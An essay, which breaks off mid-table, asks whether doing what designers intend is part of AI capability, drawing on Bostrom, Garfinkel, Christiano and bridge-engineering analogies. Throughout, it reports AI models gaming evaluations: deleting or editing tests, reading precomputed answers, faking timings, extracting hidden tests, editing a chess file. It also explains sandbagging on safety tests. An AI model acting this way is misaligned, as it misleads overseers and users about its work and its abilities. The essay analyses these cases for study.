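# Is doing what designers intend part of being capable?

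## The claim and the argument about AI risk it answers

In writing about AI safety, a misaligned system is one that competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. People who warn about such systems assume that a system can be very capable and misaligned at the same time. A common reply is that it can't be both, because a system that does not do what its designers want is simply a bad system, as a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. People have used this reply to mean several things, some of them much easier to defend than others.

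Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant to repair a program that fails its tests (short scripts that run the program and compare its output with the right answer). The assistant deletes the tests, so none fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file". An assistant that does this has failed in one sense, because the bug is still there. But it may have been able to fix the bug, in which case "disobedient" seems a better word than "incapable".

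Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark that helps tell the two apart by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires that 7 not count as prime. A correct program fails such a test, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, and on 2.9% of a similar set of short puzzles, although the prompt told it to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. On another set of puzzles, whose tests contradicted each other, its cheating fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to how well models solved the original, unaltered puzzles. Inability is therefore a poor explanation of the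 cheating, since GPT-5's behaviour changed almost completely while its programming skill stayed about the same. On the larger software tasks, a stricter prompt helped much less, reducing GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%, though giving it a way to hand the task back to a person brought the figure down to 9%. Someone who prefers the word "incapable" can still answer that needing such careful handling makes an assistant worse.

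Outside benchmarks, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents made to slow programs and found that only 3 of the 472 fixes that changed a test file removed tests. On benchmarks, by contrast, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed cheating on five suites of agent tasks generally rose from one model release to the next, with some exceptions, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

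### The classic argument

The reply is aimed at an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed from the mid-2000s onwards, and that Bostrom set out at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline it runs like this:

1. AI systems grow more capable until one of them far exceeds any person, perhaps soon after a system first matches a person.
2. The designers give this system a goal, as a separate job from making it capable.
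3. The goal is slightly wrong, because people cannot write down everything they care about.
4. The system pursues the goal it has and does great harm on the way, since money, materials and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, retells a version of the stock illustration. The owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep with a slot for a goal. He writes "maximize paperclip production" and puts it in the slot, and the machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. The story is meant to show how an innocent instruction to a very able machine could go badly, not as a forecast.

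The argument about AI risk depends on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

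The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it can sound. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent system whatever goal they chose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the name suggests a much stronger reading, on which intelligence and goals are uncorrelated and a well-behaved AI is extremely unlikely. The weak reading is hard to deny, but it shows only that a capable machine with a terrible goal could exist, not whether the methods people actually use would produce one.

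### The objection

Between 2018 and 2021, some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, re-examined the classic argument that had led many of them to work on AI. One of them, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in his 2018 talk that the argument puts events in the wrong order. In machine learning, roughly, people first choose a goal or a source of feedback, which then guides the system as it becomes more capable. He also didn't see why the subtlety of human wishes should be an insurmountable problem, since machine learning produces systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down exact rules for either.

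At about the same time, Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, separated the case into six arguments, of which the classic one was only the first. Another was that even designers who knew exactly what they wanted would not know how to make a system try to do it. A third was that AI decisions will eventually become too complex for people to give useful feedback on. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* describes a related change, in which some writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in capability but still treated misalignment as the danger. The case was therefore already changing when the objection was made, and a good reply to the paperclip story need not be a good reply to the later arguments.

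Garfinkel gave the fullest version of the objection in an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). He argued that making a system capable and giving it the right goal are deeply entangled. His simplest example is a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands with heat and cuts off the current. The strip both makes the thermostat behave as if it aimed at a steady temperature and enables it to keep one. If larger systems are like this, designers do not face the deadline that the classic argument assumes. They will not have a capable machine before they have found a goal for it, because until they can get it to do roughly what they want, nobody would call it capable or want to use it.

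The view had become common enough for Ngo to list a version of it in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of a later report of his. He gives reasons why people might doubt that AI systems will come to steer history towards their own ends. The first is that people do not picture an AI's goals as easily separable from its users' goals.

### Four claims inside it

"Following intent is part of competence" can express any of four claims, and they call for different evidence.

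The definitional claim is that "capable" means able to do what people want. By this definition, the assistant that deleted the tests was incapable, and no experiment could show otherwise. Someone can accept the definition and still fear the paperclip machine just as much, because the machine would control the world's steel even if it no longer counted as capable. Partly for this reason, Bostrom chose a thin sense of "intelligence". He wanted to ask what systems would do, and a system that falls short of some richer standard of reason might still be very powerful.

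According to the understanding claim, grasping what people mean takes the same intelligence as achieving goals. A machine clever enough to seize the world's resources would therefore also know that the factory owner never wanted it to. Garfinkel often saw this argument in opinion pieces. He rejected it as an answer to the risk argument because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, provides some evidence of this. It describes a task on which OpenAI's model o3 produced a plan to cheat. When the testers asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. This is what one would expect if the understanding claim were true but understanding what people want did not make a system do it.

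The development claim is that nobody can train a system to be competent at a task without also training it to pursue that task. This is quite different from the understanding claim. Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis and denies that a smart machine must do as people wish, but he still holds that goals and abilities take shape together. He also concedes a gap in his argument. Designers might learn to control a system well enough that it behaves coherently and looks right, but not notice that their control is incomplete. He calls this an "unhappy valley". Such a system would have learned its task and its goal together, as the development claim requires, but its goal would still be slightly wrong.

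The last claim, the release claim, is that people do not use systems that ignore intent. This is a claim about companies, customers and regulators, and it could be true even if laboratories kept producing capable, disobedient systems, as long as they didn't release them. For example, nobody would buy Garfinkel's imaginary cleaning robot that tears open cushions to get at the dust. One can also accept the other three claims and doubt this one. *Alignment report reviewer questions* gives a reason for doubt, which is that when a well-behaved system would bring very large benefits and competitors are close behind, people may go ahead while unsure whether the system they have is safe. METR's evidence on this claim is mixed. Developers have a commercial reason to stop their models cheating, since cheating hurts users, but in 2025 METR was still finding it in models from more than one developer.

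The claims also weaken the classic argument to different degrees. The definitional claim changes only the argument's terms. The understanding claim makes it less plausible that a machine would misread a request, but leaves open whether the machine would act on the right reading. If the development claim is true, we must reject the picture of a finished mind waiting for a goal, along with the deadline that depends on it. Even if that picture is correct, the harm could still be prevented if the release claim is true, provided that people can recognise a bad system before they rely on it.

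### Whose intent, and who can check it

"What people want" doesn't specify which people. An AI system has designers, who build and train it, users, who give it work, and evaluators, the people or programs that judge whether its work earns a reward in training or is accepted in use. In METR's tests of o3, OpenAI was the designer, METR was the user, and a scoring program that METR ran was the evaluator. One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. An answer like that can satisfy the evaluator but is useless to the user. Users and designers can also want different things, as when somebody asks a commercial assistant for help with a fraud. "Intent" here means the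 designers' intent, including everything they would take for granted and never write down. For a commercial assistant, most of that intent is to serve the user.

Some of this intent is checkable, meaning evaluators can verify that a system has fulfilled it before they reward or accept the work. For example, they can run one command to check whether the original tests are still in place and whether the program passes them. The rest is uncheckable, because the results come too late, checking is too expensive, or evaluators lack the knowledge. Garfinkel gives the example, taken from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of an AI system that plans cities. A council can count the houses in a plan, but it has to approve the plan long before anyone knows whether the people who live there will be happy with it.

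How easily cheating can be recognised depends on the evaluator as well as the task. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to identify cheating in records of their experiments, and the models caught 86–89% of it on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. METR notes that even when a program does the scoring, distinguishing a clever optimisation from a trick can require a specialist.

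Evaluators matter so much because of how developers make AI assistants. An assistant begins as a program that predicts text. Instruction tuning then trains it to carry out requests, typically using examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the assistant's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the assistant to produce outputs that this model scores highly. For programming and other work with a definite result, developers can use automatic tests instead of ratings. In both cases, the designers' intentions affect this training only to the extent that the score reflects them.

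Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the term for training in which a model learns an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), published by MIRI, an institute that campaigns on AI risk, gives a harmless example. A model that OpenAI used for scoring gave higher marks to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on its scores learned to mention them.

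A model earns no reward during an evaluation like METR's, so cheating there is evidence of habits it picked up in training. METR suspects that those habits come mainly from training on automatic scores, and that more training in following instructions, across more varied tasks, might remove them. It also expects similar behavior wherever a judge replaces the scoring program, because a model can then earn its reward by convincing the judge that the work is good.

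## What it means to call a system capable

The definitional claim that "capable" means able to do what people want is worth considering because it fits some ordinary uses of the word. People who call an AI system capable of a task may mean that it does the task when asked in the ordinary way (performance). They may mean that it would do the task if it tried, or with a better prompt or a little more training (latent capability). Or they may mean that it is worth having for a particular person with particular purposes (usefulness).

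Following intent is part of performance, since a system has to act on a request in order to do what the request asks for. It is a larger part of usefulness. Imagine an assistant that repairs a program and then, unasked, posts the company's source code on a public website. It did perform the repair, but the company would rather not have had its help. (Usefulness also depends on things that have little to do with intent, such as price.)

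Latent capability is what a system would do if it tried, whether or not it will try, so it doesn't include following designers' intent. Safety testers need a word for this. Before releasing a model, a company may want to know whether it could help somebody design a poison. The designers have trained it to refuse, but users often find prompts that get around such training. If "capable" covered only what designers want, a tester would have to report that a model that designs effective poisons against its designers' wishes has no capability in that area.

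### Telling inability from unwillingness

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A system that doesn't do the task must lack capability, alignment or both. Leike admits that it can be very hard to say which. A customer service agent who doesn't answer a question may not know the answer, or may have orders not to give it, and the caller can't easily find out. Leike says this difficulty is why he used to lump alignment and capability together. But the difficulty is about evidence, since the agent either knows the answer or doesn't, even if the caller never learns which.

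Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a way of getting the evidence. They were introducing Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes programs, and in an appendix they looked for problems that would not go away, and might get worse, as such models improved. They count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. Either of two findings is enough to show this:

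- Testers can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by training it on far less data than its original training used, by altering its internal workings, or by some other technique that draws out an ability rather than adding one.
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without being able to do this one.

By their criteria, a model is "intent misaligned" if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, and it is capable of both producing the preferred output and distinguishing situations where the user wants one from those where the user wants the other.

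They tested this on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote solutions containing a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. They then gave Codex each problem either alone, after three correct examples, or after three buggy ones. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger versions of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Because the same model wrote better code after correct examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it was capable of doing so. They suggest that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue a text in the same way than as trying to help, so it follows buggy code with more buggy code.

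The experiment supports the first condition better than the second. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether Codex could distinguish users who wanted correct code from users who didn't. They assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so strange that Codex could not write good code after reading them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code Codex trained on contains plenty of similar mistakes.

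The criteria have weaknesses, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An outside tester rarely knows that a model needs one ability to show another. A pupil who answers questions about a novel, for example, may have read only a summary. The line between drawing out an ability and adding one is also vague. Most adults who can't read Chinese could learn to, but we wouldn't say they already can. Read literally, the criteria would also classify an occasional mistake as misalignment, because a model that usually adds correctly is still capable of giving the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

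Paul Christiano's definition handles honest mistakes better. He proposes that an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples for its employer because it believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody knows quite how to apply "trying" or "motive" to an AI system. Some early readers also objected that it made certain dangers sound minor by classing them as mere mistakes. For example, an assistant that sincerely wants to help could still talk its user into something false and harmful.

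Christiano concedes one point to people who think that competence and alignment are inseparable. He says it may make no sense to call a system aligned if it has very little ability. An assistant that can't recognise its employer or communicate with her can hardly be trying to do what she wants. Following intent therefore requires some competence, but this doesn't support the definitional claim that competence requires following intent.

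The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin explain latent capability in more detail. They adapt the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds over many examples of the task when its output is best explained as aimed at the task. "Trying" here means only that the output is best explained this way, and doesn't require the model to have a mind.

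Harding and Sharadin illustrate the idea with addition. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, and it was aiming at the sum, its answer should change when the 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question uses the word "plus" instead of the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would still answer 57 after the number changed, so its original correct answer was a coincidence and not evidence that it can add. A refusal isn't aimed at the sum either, so it is no evidence that the model can't add. Harding and Sharadin advise testers to discard every output that was not aimed at the task and measure success among the rest, though they warn that the result becomes less reliable as more outputs are discarded.

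On this account, when developers use RLHF to stop a model producing hate speech, the training makes the model much less likely to try but usually leaves it able to succeed if it does. That is why a clever prompt or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. Similarly, if a company puts a filter between the model and the public, and the filter catches all hate speech, the product as a whole can't produce any, although the model inside it still can.

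Harding and Sharadin also discuss a case that favours the other side. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the account could be amended to require that the model have some practical way of producing the result. So a disposition can amount to an inability if nothing can change it. The assistants that cheat in tests are far from this case, since a different prompt is sometimes enough to change what they do.

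### When winning is what the designers want

Some people doubt that capability and alignment are distinct. Designers want their systems to be capable, so a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and closer to what its designers intended. Chatbots seem similar. GPT-4's answers were closer to what users wanted than GPT-3's, and this may be in good part because OpenAI used far more computing power to train it. Techniques that researchers proposed for alignment, such as RLHF, have also made systems better at their tasks.

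This is a problem for anyone who measures alignment by results, but less so for Christiano, because by his definition a weak chess program that aims to win is as aligned as a strong one. More computing power makes the weak program win more often without changing what it aims at. Even if "capability" covers everything that makes an AI system more useful, work on alignment would be only a small part of work on capability, because faster chips and better training algorithms also make systems more useful without setting their aims.

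Chess also makes the two properties look closer than they are, because winning within the rules is almost the only thing that the designers of a chess program want. A slightly different wish separates them. A father might want a program that plays against his seven-year-old daughter and loses narrowly. A stronger program that always plays to win would serve him worse than a weaker one, though nobody would say that it had become worse at chess. (The program he wants may itself have to be very strong, since losing narrowly is difficult.)

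The same training often improves both a system's abilities and how well it does what its designers intend. This is evidence for the development claim, that systems learn their abilities and their goals together. Even if that claim is true, we still need separate words for the two, just as we do for height and weight, which children also gain together.

### Three awkward cases

Suppose an accountant knows the tax code thoroughly, keeps excellent books and steals from her employer. She has the latent capability to do the job honestly, and she does most of what the firm asks, but the firm would be better off without her. People would call her both a brilliant accountant and a terrible one, and both are normal uses of English. The firm still has a reason to distinguish her from an honest colleague who loses the same amount through arithmetic mistakes, because a bookkeeping course would help him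 but make her thefts harder to find.

A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a company will add expensive safeguards only if a new model does well on a test of hacking, and the model gives wrong answers so that the company won't add them. Judged by its performance, the model can't hack. If the company relies on that result, it will release a model that hacks well and has no safeguards. The Codex criteria suggest a better test, in which the company trains the model briefly on a few similar problems and sees whether the skill appears. A score far below chance on multiple-choice questions would also be suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. But a model that fails at a believable rate can look just like a weak one, and the testers are then in the position of Leike's caller.

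In the last case, someone asks an AI agent to beat a strong chess program. The agent edits the file that stores the position, leaving its opponent with a hopeless game. The accountant had the skill and misused it, but the agent's cheating may conceal a lack of skill, and its win is no evidence that it plays chess well. Calling the agent "incapable" would also be misleading, since it found the file, worked out how the file represents a position and got the result it was after. It did rather well by Bostrom's thin standard of intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends. Whether it did the task depends on whether the task was to play good chess or to get a win on the record. The person who set the task could say at once which was meant, but a program that reads only the final result can't distinguish a win earned by good play from one made by editing the file.

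### Measuring a model that cheats

METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and for most of them it has paid skilled professionals to do the task and timed them. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. If a person needs *t* hours and the agent's horizon is *h* hours, the predicted chance has the form

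1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

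METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate of Sol's horizon therefore depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

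| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, Sol gets no credit for anything it achieved by a forbidden method. This is reasonable for measuring performance, since the instructions are part of the task. But the resulting score probably underestimates Sol's latent capability, because cheating counts as failure even if Sol could have done the task honestly. The score could also be too high, since METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

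Counting the cheats as successes means accepting any route to the score. This might suit someone who only wants to know whether Sol can get what it is after, but it distorts the scale, because the curve is based on how long people need to do each task properly. Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours, and Sol finds the answer in a file that a person could have found in one hour. Sol still gets credit for a 40-hour task. The figure of over 270 hours would be a fair estimate of Sol's engineering skill only if it could also have done the tasks it cheated on honestly.

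Leaving out the cheating attempts is closest to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since trying to steal the answer is not trying to do the task. Their warning also applies, because METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for working out where the curve should fall. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times the bottom. The remaining attempts may also be a biased sample. If Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving out the cheating attempts removes mostly tasks it would have failed, which makes it look more capable than it is.

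METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It regards its tasks as unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, which rules out the two higher figures, and even the interval around the lowest extends well past that point. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced a different estimate. Some uncertainty is normal for this measure. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR moved to its current set of tasks in January 2026. But for Sol, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for somebody barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

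METR therefore relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post because METR had used confidential information, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

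None of the three figures measures usefulness. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most paid work is messier and depends on things a newcomer wouldn't know. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. A system can fall short in this way without disobeying anyone, because it can aim at exactly the right thing and not know enough about the company to achieve it.

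In November 2026, METR published its next round of results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful.

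The definitional claim is most plausible for tasks like designing an evaluation. Whether an evaluation is good depends on what its users want to find out, so performance and usefulness are nearly the same. Latent capability is still separate. A model that produced a useless design may have been unable to produce a better one, or it may have been aiming at something else, such as a design that looked impressive. Anyone who wanted to improve the model would need to know which explanation is right.

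### What follows from the choice of word

Someone could accept all of this and still reserve "capable" for systems that follow intent. Sol would then be less capable than its raw scores suggest, and METR's usual scoring rule already partly reflects this usage. But anyone who uses the word this way must also do so when predicting that AI systems will become more capable. They would then be predicting, in part, that designers will get better at making systems do what they want, which people who warn about misalignment doubt. Rising test scores aren't enough to support that prediction, because many tests reward results, and a good result doesn't show that a system followed anyone's intent.

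The choice of word also doesn't change how Sol behaves. A company considering giving Sol its server passwords needs to know how often Sol takes forbidden routes and how far it gets when it does.

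## The comparison with bridges

People who say that following intent is part of competence often compare AI with other kinds of engineering, especially bridge building. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has remarked that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a separate subject from building bridges. The remark could be a demand that AI researchers treat doing what people want as part of their job, or a prediction that they will solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work. Russell means it as a demand, but other people use very similar comparisons to make the prediction.

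### What Russell asks of the field

Russell objects to what AI researchers have counted as success. In an interview with CNN (2023), he said that the field has from the beginning considered a system intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. This is close to Bostrom's thin sense of "intelligence". By this standard, it doesn't matter whether anybody should want those objectives achieved.

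In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short piece for the online magazine Edge, Russell (2014) proposed that the field aim instead for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to containment in nuclear fusion research. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until the nuclei join and release energy, and in most designs magnetic fields keep the hot gas away from the walls. Fusion researchers regard containment as a central part of their work rather than a side issue for safety specialists.

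The history of fusion supports the demand but not the prediction. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, so physicists could release huge amounts of fusion energy long before they could contain it. They have treated containment as central to their job ever since, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. Making a problem central to a field is worthwhile because it makes people more likely to work on it, but the problem may stay hard for decades.

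Russell's views on regulation also show that he isn't predicting that competent engineers are bound to make AI systems safe. He wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, instead of paying fines after a disaster, just as a new building must pass inspection before it opens. He would have little reason to campaign for this if he thought engineers would make the systems safe anyway.

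### The prediction

In a post on X in May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about how to control AI systems much smarter than people to worrying in 1925 about how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine was invented. Jets are now very safe, and in LeCun's view this took decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement, with no special recipe for safety. He expects intelligent systems to become safe in the same way.

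With bridges in place of jets, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Standing up is part of what a bridge is for.
2. Engineers aim to build bridges that do what they are for.
3. So finished bridges stand.
4. AI is similar, because doing what the designers intend is part of what an AI system is for, and its designers aim at it.
5. So finished AI systems will do what their designers intend.

The conclusion about bridges is true, with rare exceptions, but it doesn't follow from the two premises. For centuries, doctors tried to cure patients by bleeding them, to no benefit. The argument needs a further premise, that engineers who aim at a function usually achieve it. Defining a "finished" bridge as one that can stand would remove the need for this premise, but then the argument gives no reason to expect that anyone will finish one. In the same way, "every finished fusion power station contains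 its fuel" would be true even if nobody ever finished one.

A dispute about Paul Christiano's work in 2021 depended on this further premise. Christiano was looking for training methods that would prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. He described this failure as extreme and somewhat strange, and said it should be possible to avoid. A critic objected that any simple method known at the time would produce it, so calling it strange would mislead newcomers about how hard it is to prevent.

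Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet anyone could make money by betting that real bridges will survive their first day. What happens "by default" therefore depends on whether one means the default among all possible designs or the default given how people actually build things. The commenter linked this to Garfinkel's objection to the classic argument, which is that counting how many possible AI designs would be dangerous doesn't show which designs people are likely to build. The commenter didn't claim that AI would turn out like bridges, and gave specific technical reasons why it might not, such as a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to.

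The reply was that the bet on bridges depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over, and that nobody could yet do this for AI. Another commenter asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had seen enough collapses to develop exact models.

The commenter who compared AI with bridges was right that the share of bad designs among all possible ones tells us little, but as the reply correctly said, a low rate of failure among real bridges is evidence about engineers who already know how to build them. Neither point shows whether AI developers are in that position. Someone who thinks today's assistants mostly do as they are asked may see them as small bridges that stand, from which developers can work up to larger ones. But the critic was talking about systems far more capable than their makers, and nobody has built one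 to test.

### Why bridges stand

Bridges are now extremely reliable. Caprani (2018), in *Bridge maintenance is expensive, but delaying can be costlier*, calls them the safest of all major structures and puts the risk of death from a bridge collapse at around one in 100 million. He wrote just after a motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed, and argued in part that this safety record depends on money and effort. At least five conditions help to explain this record.

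Engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will have to carry, because they can weigh lorries and measure wind. Much of this knowledge came from disasters. In 1879, the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm while a train was crossing it. Its designer had made almost no allowance for wind. Afterwards, British engineers had to design railway bridges for a specified wind pressure, and the Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, is still in use.

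Engineers also build in a safety margin. An engineer who expects a cable to carry 1,000 tonnes may choose one that can carry 2,500, in case the steel is poor or the traffic is heavier than expected. Margins are useful because strength and load are measured in the same units, and because a bridge that can hold a 40-tonne lorry can nearly always hold a 20-tonne one.

Inspection catches many of the faults that appear later. In 2023, officials in Rhode Island closed a busy bridge over the Seekonk River after an engineer found broken steel rods. Drivers faced more than a year of delays while crews tore most of the bridge down for an emergency replacement, according to the video series Practical Engineering. The closure and replacement were expensive and unpopular, but nobody was hurt in a collapse.

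People can also be held to account when a bridge fails. An engineer who signs the drawings can lose a licence, firms can be sued, and officials can lose their jobs. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007 and killed 13 people, reporters and politicians immediately focused on Carol Molnau, who ran the state's transportation department. Within a week, MPR News' *Bridge collapse arms Molnau critics* (2007) quoted the chairman of the state senate's transportation committee saying he no longer had confidence in her.

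This kind of accountability depends on the last condition, that everyone can see the failure. The collapse of the Minneapolis bridge was obvious. Investigators could also recover the pieces, and they found that the designers had made some of the steel plates joining the beams about half as thick as they should have been. The safety margin had kept the bridge standing for forty years despite this mistake, and inspectors didn't find it because they were looking for rust and cracks rather than errors in the original calculations.

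Even for bridges, the conditions can stop holding. Baltimore's Key Bridge opened in 1977 and collapsed in 2024, when a container ship much larger than those its designers had in mind struck a pier. According to George Washington University's *Badie Discusses Critical Bridge Vulnerabilities and Funding Challenges in Politico* (2026), a federal report on the collapse identified 12 old American bridges at risk of a similar catastrophe. All 12 exceed the level of risk that engineers consider acceptable, and some states don't have the money to fix them. The engineers know what the bridges' function requires and would like to provide it, but the bridges remain in use without it.

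### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later. Its main span of 2,800 feet was the third longest in the world, although it carried only two lanes of traffic. An early design had stiffened the roadway with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, one of the most respected bridge engineers in the country, replaced them with solid girders eight feet deep. The girders were cheaper and looked more graceful, but they left the roadway much more flexible.

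The bridge fell in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of a much stronger one. The engineers who investigated for the federal government concluded in 1941 that it had been safe against all the static (steady) forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered. On the day of the collapse, the roadway began to twist, which changed the flow of air around it so that the wind twisted it further. Engineers already knew this effect, called flutter, as a danger to aircraft wings, but they didn't calculate it for bridges.

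The missing condition was knowledge of the loads. Moisseiff intended the bridge to survive the winds at Tacoma, but the specification only required it to withstand a steady pressure, and the bridge met that requirement. The generous margin he left against steady pressure gave little protection against a motion that the wind kept reinforcing.

The other conditions mostly held, and they limited the damage. The roadway moved so much from the start that workers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. A professor at the University of Washington was already testing models of the bridge, and he had proposed changes to its shape only days before it fell. The only death was a dog's. The collapse happened in daylight and was filmed, so no one could deny it, and engineers began to test long bridges in wind tunnels. The replacement, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep.

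This is the kind of progress that LeCun describes, except that wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, whose roadway twisted violently before it fell in 1854. Later engineers built heavier, stiffer bridges that didn't have this problem. A long run of successes led designers to believe they understood why their bridges stood, and they eventually stopped thinking about the problem.

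### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and contribute to smog. American regulators measured these emissions from new cars in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other clues to detect when the car was being tested. The software kept the emission controls fully working during a test and turned them down on the road.

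Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. The legal limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

| Car | Emissions on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route |
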